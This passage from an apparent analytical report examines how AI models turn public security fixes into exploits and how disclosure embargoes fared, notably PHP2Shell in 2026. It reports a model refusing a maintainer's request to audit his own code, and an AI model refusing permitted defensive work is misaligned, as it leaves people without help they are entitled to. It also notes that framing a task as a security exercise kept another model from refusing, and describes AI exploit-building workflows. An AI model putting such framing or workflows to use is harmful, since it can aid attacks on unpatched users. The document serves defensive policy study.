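The missing control group matters because a model that called every change a security fix would have passed. Suppose that ten of every thousand changes are security fixes, close to the share that Barth and colleagues found in Firefox, and that a model spots all ten but also flags a tenth of the other changes. It would flag 109 changes, so an attacker would have to sort through about 11 for each security fix. That was a lot of work when an expert had to examine each one, but it may not be much of an obstacle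 if a model can also try to build the exploits.

### cohttp: probes within ten minutes

Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of cohttp, watched for attacks while he fixed a flaw in the library, which programs in the OCaml language use to send and receive web traffic. The flaw allowed path traversal, so a web request could reach files outside the folder a server was supposed to share. Someone had found it with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, and Madhavapeddy received a private report through the trading firm Jane Street in mid-August 2026.

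After discussing possible fixes with the person who reported the flaw, Madhavapeddy proposed one publicly so that more people could review it. He writes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that about ten minutes later, his web server received requests that fitted the flaw. Users could not install the fixed version, cohttp 6.3.0, until 22 August. He writes that normally review takes a few days and a release within a week or two is reasonable.

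Madhavapeddy infers that automated watchers had noticed the proposed change. They may have, but the server logs can't prove it, because scanners routinely try path traversal, an old kind of flaw, on web servers without knowing what software they run. Judging whether the timing was a coincidence would require knowing how often such requests arrived on ordinary days. If one came every two hours on average, the chance of seeing one within any given ten minutes would be about 8%, and if one came every 20 minutes, it would be about 39%. A simultaneous rise in such requests on other cohttp servers would be much stronger evidence. The requests also don't show whether the sender used AI, or whether an attack would have worked.

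Madhavapeddy's other finding comes from a test he ran before the repair was public, and it does not depend on the logs. He asked an AI agent to check the affected code for problems in how the library handled file paths. Claude Fable refused on security grounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, did the search and found several related flaws. His agent then built an exploit against a local test server in under a minute.

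Madhavapeddy concludes that the rumour of a flaw is enough. But his agent had more than a rumour, because he had told it where to look and what kind of mistake to look for. *HoF-Bench* gave its models similar help, and they still missed many of the harder flaws. An attacker who heard only that cohttp had a security problem would have had to search for longer, though the search might still have been short because the library is small.

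A 2024 experiment had already shown how much a description helps. Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent 15 published flaws, and it exploited 13 of them (87%) with the CVE description and one (7%) without it. These figures are mainly of historical interest, because current models are far stronger without a description, as shown by the flaws they find on their own. A CVE description is also usually more detailed than a rumour.

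This creates a problem for maintainers, who often have to reveal something before they can release a fix. They may need to ask a colleague about a function, or warn users to turn off a feature. Madhavapeddy worries that even a question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten branch could now be enough for someone else's agent to find the flaw. If a flaw is easy to find once someone knows where to look, an embargo that hides the details but reveals the general area may offer very little protection.

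### What "minus seven days" measures

Madhavapeddy also cites a widely repeated statistic from Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, which puts the mean time to exploit at minus seven days. Analysts count the days from the release of a patch to the first known attack, so the number is negative when the attack comes before the patch. He says the mean was about 63 days in 2018–2019 and fell below zero in 2024.

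Zero-days can therefore pull the average down a long way. If attackers exploit eight flaws five days after the patch and two flaws 55 days before it, the mean time from patch to attack is minus seven days ((8 × 5 − 2 × 55) / 10), but the median is plus five. A negative mean doesn't imply that attacks usually come before the patch. The mean could also fall because investigators discovered more old zero-day attacks, even if nobody was analysing patches any faster.

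The statistic covers only flaws known to have been attacked, which are a small minority. It also includes zero-days, which were attacked before there was a patch to learn from. To measure how quickly attackers use published information, one should exclude the zero-days and look at the remaining intervals. Madhavapeddy gives two examples from 2026. Attackers tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming notebook, nine hours after its advisory appeared, although nobody had published an exploit. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, it took 20 hours.

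Exploits usually took longer to appear in earlier years. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis of 25 flaws by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 took a month or more to exploit. An "N-day" is a flaw that is already public but still unrepaired on some machines. WannaCry, the malware that spread worldwide in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. Two fast cases from 2026 can't establish a trend by themselves, because people are more likely to remember and report fast cases.

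### From a fix to an exploit in hours

Experiments give a better idea of what models can do with a fix, because researchers can count failures as well as successes. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's own models on fixes for Firefox and Windows. Ament, Edelman and Barry later tested an open-weight model on Firefox for the research group Epoch AI (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026).

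| | Anthropic: Firefox | Anthropic: Windows | Epoch AI: Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM 5.3 |
| What it attacked | The JavaScript engine alone | A complete Windows machine | The whole browser |
| What it started from | 18 fixes | 21 fixes | Fixes awaiting release, for 6 versions |
| Successes | 8 exploits | 8 exploits | All 6 versions |
| Time | First in under an hour, all 8 in about 12 hours | First crash in 31 minutes | Fastest run 12 hours, limit 48 |
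| Computing cost | Not given | About $2,000 per exploit | About $1,000 per version |

In Anthropic's Firefox test, each model received the public source code change, the name of the affected component, the severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access. The researchers removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the fix, since such a test can show how to trigger the flaw. They counted an exploit only if it read a secret file that the engine should not have been able to reach, and if it failed on the fixed copy.

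Mythos Preview could crash the engine using 14 of the 18 flaws. Turning a crash into control over the program was much harder and separated the models more clearly. Among the other models, Claude Opus 4.8 managed two exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the rest none. If its work is timed from the moment the fix became public, Mythos Preview finished its first exploit 18 days before Mozilla released Firefox 148, which carried the fix.

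A complete browser has further protections around its JavaScript engine, so these eight exploits would not have been enough to steal from a Firefox user. To test the harder task of attacking the complete browser, Epoch AI's researchers asked GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August, to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to an attacker. The visitor would only have to open the page. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public on each version's release date.

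The $1,000 is what each attack cost once the set-up was in place. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on computing for their Firefox research, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. Spread over the six versions, that is at least about $17,000 each. A criminal group starting from nothing would have to pay for some of the same groundwork, but it would not need to measure anything carefully and could reuse the set-up every week. So $1,000 is too low for a first attack and probably about right for later ones.

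Against the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM 5.3 combined a flaw it had learned about from a public fix with a second flaw that nobody had published. The first gave it control over memory inside the browser, but it needed the second to get past the protections that still kept it away from the user's files. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect this fix to make later attacks harder.

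This weakens the claim that a public fix alone was enough. It also suggests that keeping fixes secret would not solve the whole problem, since the model could use an unpublished flaw as well. Encouragingly for browser makers, a repair to the outer protections can block many attacks at once, including those that start from fixes not yet released to users.

Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed, although Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 on computing. They caution that better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. That is reasonable, but the failure still shows that the same model and a similar budget aren't enough to compromise every browser, and that an attacker would have done better to target Firefox.

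### Closed software and the open-weight lag

Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so Anthropic's researchers gave the models the old and new versions of the compiled program. They also provided an automated reconstruction of the source code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short advisory. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It then turned eight flaws into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in all. None of the other models produced a complete exploit.

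Closed source therefore makes the work harder without preventing it. Its main advantage is that the fix stays hidden until release day, so the only delay after that is installation. On Windows Autopatch, a service that manages updates for organisations, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices, and a forced restart follows on day 11. In Anthropic's study, Firefox users also had to wait for the release, which came a median of 19 days after the fix became public.

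The Windows results also cast doubt on using Microsoft's ratings to decide which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Triggering a flaw is only part of an attack, so the ratings may still be of some use for ranking patches. But waiting a month to patch a flaw rated "unlikely" is riskier than Microsoft's wording suggests.

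Anthropic can restrict who uses its models and block requests that look harmful, but it turned these safeguards off for the tests. Developers can't control open-weight models this way, because anyone can run a copy privately. GLM 5.3 did not refuse when Ament and colleagues described their task as a security exercise, even when they used copies hosted by providers.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in security skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, similarly found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same security skills as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

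This means maintainers can expect that, within about half a year, anyone will be able to do what a restricted model can do now. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That is enough time to install some urgent fixes, but not for a project to change how it reviews and releases code.

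### Fixed on the main branch, missing from the release

In all of these cases, a fixed version was at least on its way. Sometimes, though, developers fix the main branch, where they write new code, and never copy the fix into the version people run. Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca Security calls this a backport gap. It has no set end date, because nobody has planned a release that would close it.

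In Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Nisimi blames missing backports on the way small projects work. Only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, and they usually copy fixes to those versions by hand. Some projects have a label that should start the copying automatically, but developers forget to apply it, or the automation fails. Most of the maintainers in his cases knew they were fixing a security flaw. The note on the change often included a security advisory number, which made it easy for him to find the versions without the fix and would make it easy for an attacker too.

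Nisimi says his automated search has found thousands of backport gaps. The total is hard to judge because he has not published the list and his company sells security products. Some of the missing fixes may concern code that the released version doesn't contain or can't reach. Maintainers can easily check their own project for gaps before an outsider does, by comparing the security fixes on the main branch with those in the latest release.

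### Shortening the wait

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. To estimate how much this can help, suppose fixes become public at random times, each one ships in the next release, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit.

| Time between releases | Fixes that attackers can exploit before release | Average time open to attack before release |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 93% | 12 days |
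| One week | 71% | 1.8 days |
| Two days | None | None |

Weekly releases still leave most flaws open to attack for a while after their fixes are public, but they cut the average exposure by 85%. If attackers need only 12 hours, the weekly average rises to about three days, which is still far better than a month. These figures are optimistic because a fix often has to pass through a test version first, and weekly releases help only if developers move it quickly into the version that most people use. People then have to restart their browsers to get the fix. Ament and colleagues recommend moving fixes out of testing quickly and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

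Google can send an update directly to Chrome, but Madhavapeddy can't do the same for cohttp, because it is part of other people's programs and he has no control over when they rebuild them. The kernel's developers have the same problem, since most people get the kernel through a distributor. Faster releases upstream would help these users only if everyone downstream also updated faster.

Another option is to give users a temporary defence before the repair is ready. For Dirty Frag, administrators could turn off the affected parts of the kernel. According to iTnews, this also stopped IPsec, which protects network traffic, and the Andrew File System, which some organisations use to share files. A company that relied on either had to choose between staying vulnerable and losing that service. Everyone else could use the workaround immediately with little disruption.

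Telling people which feature to turn off as a temporary defence also tells attackers where to look. Madhavapeddy's experience with DeepSeek suggests that this may be all the information they need. Announcing the defence first makes most sense when administrators can apply it within hours and few of them need the feature. When most users will ignore the notice, as they would with a library inside another program, it may help attackers more than defenders.

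Ament and colleagues also suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Barth and colleagues suggested in 2011. This would have prevented _SiCk's exploit, at least in the form it took. In the two-stage formula, keeping a fix private replaces days when the fix is visible with days when the flaw is still secret. That is usually better, unless other people can easily find the flaw or the private work takes much longer.

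Kroah-Hartman thinks it would take much longer. The people who understand a piece of kernel code are its maintainers, and he argues that forcing a "tiny group" to do all the work privately would make security worse. Jacob Bachmeyer argues that embargoes in general take effort to run, and that this effort can itself delay the patch. Jonathan Corbet, a long-standing member of the kernel community, has the same worry about Akrites, a confidential repair scheme that the Linux Foundation and a group of companies have launched. He doubts that flaws found by language models are secret in the first place.

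Repairing a flaw in private also means that fewer people review the fix. Madhavapeddy published his proposed change because he wanted more people to check it. If Kim's account is right, Fragnesia shows the need for such checks, because a hurried repair can create a new flaw. But that faulty repair had been through public review and nobody caught the problem in time, so the case is poor evidence for public review.

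Under Solar Designer's more modest proposal, kernel developers would keep fixing flaws in public but would privately warn distributors about the few that are about to become high-profile, ideally a week before full publication and never more than 14 days before. For Copy Fail, a warning could have given distributors time to prepare with almost no downside, because the fix was already public and they lacked only a reason to hurry. For Dirty Frag, a warning on 30 April instead of 7 May would have given them an extra week.

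Such warnings would need more cooperation than there is now. In March 2026, the security company Qualys wrote on the oss-security list that linux-distros members had tested patches thoroughly and prepared their updates in advance, which had clearly been useful. But Qualys had decided to deal only with the kernel's security team from then on, because the two groups' rules had become too hard to reconcile.

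The right amount of secrecy also depends on how difficult the flaw was to find. On the oss-security list in April 2026, Greg Dahlman distinguished a flaw that someone found with a small model on a home computer from one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. He argued that treating both as public would constantly interrupt maintainers and so slow down repairs. A flaw that was expensive to find is better suited to a private branch, provided everyone who knows about it keeps quiet until release day, which didn't happen with PHP in October 2026.

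## PHP, October 2026: a two-month embargo that broke a day early

PHP's developers followed 2011 advice from Barth and colleagues to keep security repairs private until release day. PHP is an open-source language for building websites, and *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) cites an estimate that it runs more than 70% of all sites. On 21 October 2026 the project released repairs for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Either could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. The repair took ten weeks, and word of it got out the day before the release.

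The more dangerous flaw involved PHP's memory limit. Most of the dates for it come from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) and Alexandre Daubois's *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026). The Foundation is a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, including Daubois.

| Date | The memory-limit flaw |
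|---|---|
| Found | First signs in 2024, a working attack by August 2026 |
| Reported | 11 August 2026 |
| Fix written | Proposed on 25 September, final version on 18 October |
| Fix visible | 21 October, 07:41 UTC, in software from the company Chainguard |
| Fix released | 21 October, about 14:00 UTC |
| Fix installed | Within hours on some servers, perhaps never on many others |
| First attack | An attempt on 17 October, reports of success by 26 October |

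### A repair that stalled in 2024

In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP's source code. It was the first outside audit in years, and a tight budget limited it to the most critical parts, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing a problem Quarkslab had reported, a developer noticed the first signs of the memory-limit flaw.

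PHP limits the memory each request can use, to 128 megabytes by default. When a request reached the limit, PHP stopped what it was doing and jumped to its error handling. If it was building a record at the time, the unfinished record remained, and PHP could later treat it as complete. The other PHP2Shell flaw was similar. After a fatal error, PHP could keep using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

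Almost every part of PHP allocates memory, so the interruption could come almost anywhere. The security team drew up several repairs, and Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, describes the drawbacks of each. One would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to overload servers, and a third would have required changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, and the few developers who knew this part of PHP well had other work to do. The repair stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation now calls "a structural failure".

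Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that PHP decided against taking any action in 2024. That is harsher than the Foundation's own account, in which the team tried to agree and failed. Some of the hesitation was reasonable, because nobody could make a possible attack sketched in 2024 work, and a fix that broke websites would certainly have done harm.

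A disclosure deadline might have forced a choice, but in 2024 only PHP's own developers were known to have noticed the problem. The 90-day custom doesn't help when a project finds a flaw itself and then puts off fixing it. The Foundation says the security team is moving towards majority decisions, and that a fix stalled in this way would now reach the Foundation's leadership much sooner.

### Calif, OpenAI, Wiz and Chainguard find the same flaw

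In May 2026 the Foundation set up a security team with a grant from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security (PHP Foundation, 2026). It also worked with Alpha-Omega to scan PHP using Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Foundation credits reports from the security firm Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, not that scan, with revealing how dangerous the memory-limit flaw was.

Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported an attack that worked without special conditions. Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and Wiz reported more ways to attack it on 24 August.

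Calif and OpenAI reported the flaw on the same day, which is less surprising than it looks because Calif was using OpenAI's model and OpenAI presumably was too. Wiz's report, 13 days later, is better evidence that others could find the flaw. Greig also lists the security company Trail of Bits among the finders, but the Foundation says only that the company has been auditing PHP.

Chainguard, which sells hardened copies of open-source software, found the flaw on the night of 16 October. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports that, according to Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, one of the original researchers had told the company that day that something was coming in PHP. Lorenc says Chainguard then gave a leading AI model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and the model found the same flaw within hours.

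Lorenc told this story to justify a controversial decision, so he had reason to stress how easy the search was. But if his account is accurate, it is stronger evidence for Madhavapeddy's worry about rumours than Madhavapeddy's own cohttp test, because Chainguard knew only the name of a very large program. Chainguard's success also suggests that the chance of rediscovery rose during 2026, as stronger models came out. If a team judged the flaw hard to find in 2024, that judgment might have been right at the time but badly wrong by 2026.

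### Why the repair touched 390 files

The developers eventually changed what happens when a request reaches its memory limit. PHP now records the problem, lets the current operation finish, and stops the request at the next safe point. If the request's memory use reaches a hard ceiling, normally twice the limit, before then, PHP shuts the process down.

The idea is simple, but PHP's developers had written a lot of code on the assumption that running out of memory ends an operation immediately. They had to find every place where that mattered, and the finished fix changed 390 files. Volker Dusch, who coordinated much of the response for the Foundation, said that missing a single place would be a problem. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, names Ilija, Arnaud and Jakub as the developers who did most of this work.

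The team proposed a repair on 25 September, 45 days after Calif's report, and took another 23 days to finish it. CERT/CC's standard 45-day deadline would have expired the day the repair was proposed, and Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline would have expired on 9 November. The Foundation made the flaw its security staff's top priority, and people eventually worked on it through weekends and around the clock. The team was also sorting through AI-assisted reports. Since July, more than 100 of these had turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

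The team spent most of the two months repairing the flaw. The final version of the repair came on 18 October, only four days before the planned release on 22 October. A shorter embargo would have meant publishing the flaw without a repair or shipping an unfinished one.

### Preparing distributors, cloud companies and governments

PHP's developers publish source code, but most people install PHP from someone else. The fix had to pass through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the official container images, which bundle PHP with everything it needs to run and which other people use as a base for their own images. PHP's team gave distributors the fix early so that users could update as soon as the flaws became public.

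The team also worked with firms such as Cloudflare that run web application firewalls, which block malicious requests before they reach a website. They could protect sites whose owners were slow to update. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team did not know directly, and OpenAI and its partners brought in several US government bodies. Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, said close to 100 vendors were working to the embargo.

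### How the secret got out

At about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, the CVE numbers of the two flaws began to circulate on forums and social media, though Lorenc dates the first leaks to Monday. One source was a post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, by a user called petecooper, who cited someone reliable. The post soon came down, but screenshots had already spread, and petecooper later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, petecooper had heard the news from a contact, wanted to warn people who follow PHP's four-week release cycle, and did not know about an embargo. If that is true, it was the contact who committed the breach of trust.

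At about 20:00 UTC, Calif published a video of its exploit working against real targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread. The Foundation calls the publication a mistake and says the video sped up other people's work on exploits.

The security company watchTowr also publicly confirmed that the flaws were real and gave both CVE numbers. "We were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET," it wrote. Daubois blames the early release on several people who "chose not to wait". That criticism is fair to watchTowr, which evidently knew the date, but less fair to petecooper, or to Calif if the video really was a mistake.

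The leaks gave operators a warning, but much of the information was wrong. The severity score people circulated was 10.0, while PHP's was 9.2, and watchTowr's list of affected versions included PHP 6, which was never released. The most repeated advice was to turn off the feature that tracks file uploads. Anyone who relied on this was still open to the memory-limit attack, since PHP recommended it only for the other flaw. Daubois did not find PHP's first-choice workaround for the memory-limit attack in any of the write-ups he read.

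PHP brought its public announcement forward and moved the release from Thursday to Wednesday. It could not release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. Daniel Scherzer pushed the changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, prepared installable packages (EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff*, 2026). The release came about 23 hours after the first leak on Tuesday.

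### Chainguard's six hours

Chainguard published images containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, about six hours before the new release time. The Foundation complained that any attacker could now study the compiled fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Anthropic's tests on Windows had shown that a model can work from compiled code too.

Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment, but Lorenc then defended the decision on LinkedIn. He apologised for the stress it had caused the maintainers and gave three reasons: Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, much was already public, and several vendors had confirmed attacks on Tuesday night. He said disclosure guidelines allow an early release in such cases, and that Chainguard had made the images available to everyone and notified the group immediately.

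Adermann replied that there were no confirmed exploits. He said vendors on the shared Slack channel had reported only people probing, and that Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. Both statements about notification would be true if Lorenc notified other members of the group but not PHP, which he may have done. The disagreement over exploits is harder to reconcile and can't be settled without the Slack messages.

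A rough calculation shows how much depends on that point. Suppose that 1% of PHP servers could switch to Chainguard's images at once. They would escape six hours of risk, while the other 99% would spend those hours exposed to attackers who could study the repair. Let a be the rate at which attackers get a working exploit without the images, and b the higher rate with them. The early release lowers the total risk only if

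```
0.01a > 0.99(b − a), which means a > 0.99b
```

Chainguard's decision helped overall only if attackers gained almost nothing from seeing the fix. That is plausible if working exploits were already in use, as Lorenc believed, and very unlikely if people were only probing. PHP's team knew of no working exploit when the six hours were up, so the images had probably done little harm by then. But Lorenc could not have known that in advance, and most of the risk fell on people who had no say in his decision.

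Another distributor, Broadcom, waited for PHP to publish and released its images less than an hour later (Broadcom, 2026). Broadcom also sells hardened images, and its post is partly an advertisement to customers who might choose a rival, but it does show that a prepared distributor loses little by waiting. Broadcom also says it privately released patches to its most critical infrastructure customers that week, but doesn't say for which software.

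### Were there attacks before the release?

Several reports put the first exploitation attempts before PHP's release. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one four days earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) gives the same date, 17 October, and says that mass activity began shortly after the release. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) mentions several security companies that saw attempts before the release. For later attacks, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) points to a 26 October story about successful exploitation.

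| When | Whose account | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon, through InfoQ | An attempt |
| Night of 20 October | Dan Lorenc, Chainguard | Several vendors had confirmed exploits in use |
| Night of 20 October | Nils Adermann, PHP Foundation | Probing, but no confirmed exploit |
| Morning of 21 October | Cloudflare, through Daubois | Early attacks |
| At the release | PHP's security team | No working exploit identified |
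| Soon after the release | Arghire | Mass activity |
| By 26 October | Slashdot | Successful exploitation |

Apart from Lorenc's and Adermann's, these accounts can all be true. Attackers can try an exploit for days before it works, and several companies can record those attempts while PHP's team finds no working exploit.

Early sightings of this kind usually come from honeypots, decoy computers that companies put on the internet to record whatever strangers send them. A honeypot record gives a reliable time and often preserves the request itself. If the request closely matches an unpublished flaw, someone probably knew about the flaw by then. The record doesn't show whether the request would have worked on a real server, or whether the sender meant harm. On 17 October, Chainguard was helping to test the fix, and other organisations may have been doing the same. The request that Amazon saw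 could have come from one of these testers, or from a criminal who had heard a rumour or found the flaw independently.

A honeypot can also miss the most serious attacks. Someone with a valuable secret exploit would use it against a chosen target rather than across the whole internet, where a honeypot might catch it. Attacks may therefore have occurred before 17 October.

The PHP team's failure to identify a working exploit has a similar limit as evidence. The team examined the exploits circulating online, many of which were worthless. Dusch said that several he checked worked only against a specially altered container. This is good evidence that few people could attack PHP on Tuesday night, but much weaker evidence that no capable attacker had a working exploit and kept quiet about it. Calif and Chainguard had each shown that such an exploit was possible.

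If the 17 October attempt was hostile, the embargo had already failed three days before the public leak. Even then, PHP could have released the fix only a few days sooner, because the final version wasn't ready until 18 October.

### Who was left without a repair

PHP released fixed versions only for its four supported branches, 8.2 to 8.5. Greig cites an analysis by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, showed a version that PHP no longer supports. Another 85,000, less than 2% of the total, were running the latest version available before the emergency release.

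These are counts of addresses with PHP, not of servers that someone could break into. One address may serve a single website or thousands. A distributor such as Debian may also add security fixes without changing PHP's main version number, so a server that looks old can be up to date. Some servers hide their version, so 15% is a minimum for unsupported ones. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that roughly 50% of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch. This is a forecast of what owners will do, which no count can confirm yet.

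It is also unclear how exposed the oldest versions are. Daubois found the same abrupt jump to error handling in PHP 5.3's memory code, but had not seen anyone demonstrate an attack on versions that old. Anyone still running them should probably assume that those versions have the flaw.

PHP's team helped to coordinate work to backport the fix to some versions it no longer supports. Whether owners got a fix depended on who packaged their copy. LinuxServer.io, a group that packages popular web applications, had updated all its supported images by noon on 22 October. Its notice, *PHP CVE-2026-109618/109619* (2026), warned that older images would not get the fix. Operators who had pinned their systems to a particular version, a common way to avoid unexpected changes, had to change that setting themselves.

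Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and Krazit reports that many did so before the patches came out. An early warning can therefore help site owners even before they have a patch, if their site can be offline for a day.

### The November release

On 23 October, two days after the emergency release, PHP disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-115560, without a fix. Attackers could exploit it only on sites with an unusual combination of settings, and site owners could protect themselves by turning off upload tracking, which PHP had already recommended in its PHP2Shell advisory. PHP therefore left the fix to its regular schedule, and users waited 27 days for it.

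This was the opposite of how PHP had treated the memory-limit flaw, and it was sensible. Few sites were at risk, the workaround was quick and harmless for most of them, and secrecy would have kept it from the people who needed it.

The scheduled release came on 19 November, with updates for all four supported branches, as Gonzales (2026) reports in *PHP Releases Critical Security Patches*. It fixed seven critical flaws, one of which was left by the incomplete October fix for PHP2Shell, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Some users who updated in October therefore remained partly vulnerable for 29 days, during which attackers could read the October fix and look for places it had missed.

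Dusch had warned about this. Experts worked in private for ten weeks, with help from AI companies, and still did not find every case. More reviewers might have caught the gap, although public review had not prevented Fragnesia in Linux. Another month of secrecy would not have been worth the risk, because so many groups had found the main flaw by October.

### OpenAI's five stages

The day after the release, Zorz reported that OpenAI had drawn on its experience with PHP to create a process for handling critical flaws that affect many products at once. The right-hand column below matches each stage to what happened with PHP.

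| Stage | What happens | In the PHP case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build and test a repair | 11 August to 18 October |
| 2 | Organisations that need time get a head start | Distributors built packages and firewall companies wrote filters |
| 3 | Responders bring in governments | OpenAI and its partners brought in two White House bodies (the Super Intelligence Force and the national cyber director's office), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners abroad |
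| 4 | Maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators | Close to 100 vendors by the end |
| 5 | After the release, responders publish guidance and help operators update | From 21 October |

Stage 1 testing includes asking leading AI models to find ways around the repair and similar flaws nearby. The November release is a reminder that a clean result from such a test doesn't prove that a repair is complete.

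OpenAI proposes deciding who should hear about a flaw early based on an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision. Each participant should get only what its job requires, which could range from signs of an attack in network logs to a working exploit. The group would reconsider its timetable if attackers start using the flaw, the flaw leaks, a public change gives it away, or the repair stalls.

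The tests of role and time are easy to apply. Debian has to build packages and Cloudflare has to write filters, so both have a clear claim to membership, while a company that only wants to reassure its own customers has a weaker one. Trustworthiness is much harder to test in advance. Calif had kept the flaw secret for ten weeks before it published the video, and Chainguard would have looked like an ideal member until the morning it broke the embargo.

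OpenAI left several questions open, including how long an embargo should last, how to weigh notifying more people against the risk of a leak, and how to repair versions that no longer get updates. It also asked whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a flaw to patch systems they own but can no longer log in to. OpenAI has a stake in the answers because it sells the models, runs Patch the Planet and expects to report many more such flaws. Leaving the final decision to maintainers limits OpenAI's influence, though a small team may find it hard to overrule a company that supplies both the reports and the tools.

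### Did the wide circle cause the leak?

A larger group is more likely to leak. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that it gets out is about 10% with ten members and 63% with 100. If better vetting cuts each member's chance to 0.1%, the chance for a group of 100 falls to about 10%. These rates are only illustrative and treat members as independent. The dates also fit this explanation, since the secret held for 70 days and got out only after the repair was final and many distributors were working on it.

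But the most damaging leak, the video, could have happened even if fewer people had been told in advance. Calif published it and, as the original reporter, would have been in even the smallest group. The posts that started the trouble on Tuesday contained CVE numbers, a wrong score and a wrong release time, but no technical details. Telling more people in advance may well explain how petecooper's contact heard the news, and it does explain Chainguard's images, because Chainguard received the full details on 17 October.

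PHP could instead have told almost nobody and published the source code as soon as it was ready. Distributors would then have started packaging a 390-file change just as attackers started reading it. Copy Fail had shown in April what happens when distributors are unprepared. With PHP, some distributors had packages out within the hour, and firewall companies had filters ready. Nobody can measure how many break-ins this prevented, but the early notice shortened PHP's schedule by only about a day, and a few days without packages would probably have been much worse for its users.

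PHP could still have been better prepared for a leak. When the CVE numbers appeared on Tuesday afternoon, the code had been final for two days, but the distributors' packages were not ready and users had to wait another 23 hours. A project could ask the main distributors to finish their packages before it tells anyone who needs less time to prepare. It could then release within an hour or two of a leak, so a member would gain very little by breaking the embargo.

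## Anthropic's mass reporting to open-source projects, and the deadlines finders set

Even with help from OpenAI, several security companies and a foundation, PHP's developers needed ten weeks to repair one difficult flaw. Most open-source projects can't expect that much help, and AI companies are now sending them thousands of reports. Anthropic's effort is the easiest to examine because the company publishes running totals. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws.

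### From scan to publication

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and other partners in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* explains that the partners were to secure important software before attackers could use AI against it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that in May it began to let them tell maintainers, other companies, regulators and the public, subject to the usual disclosure norms.

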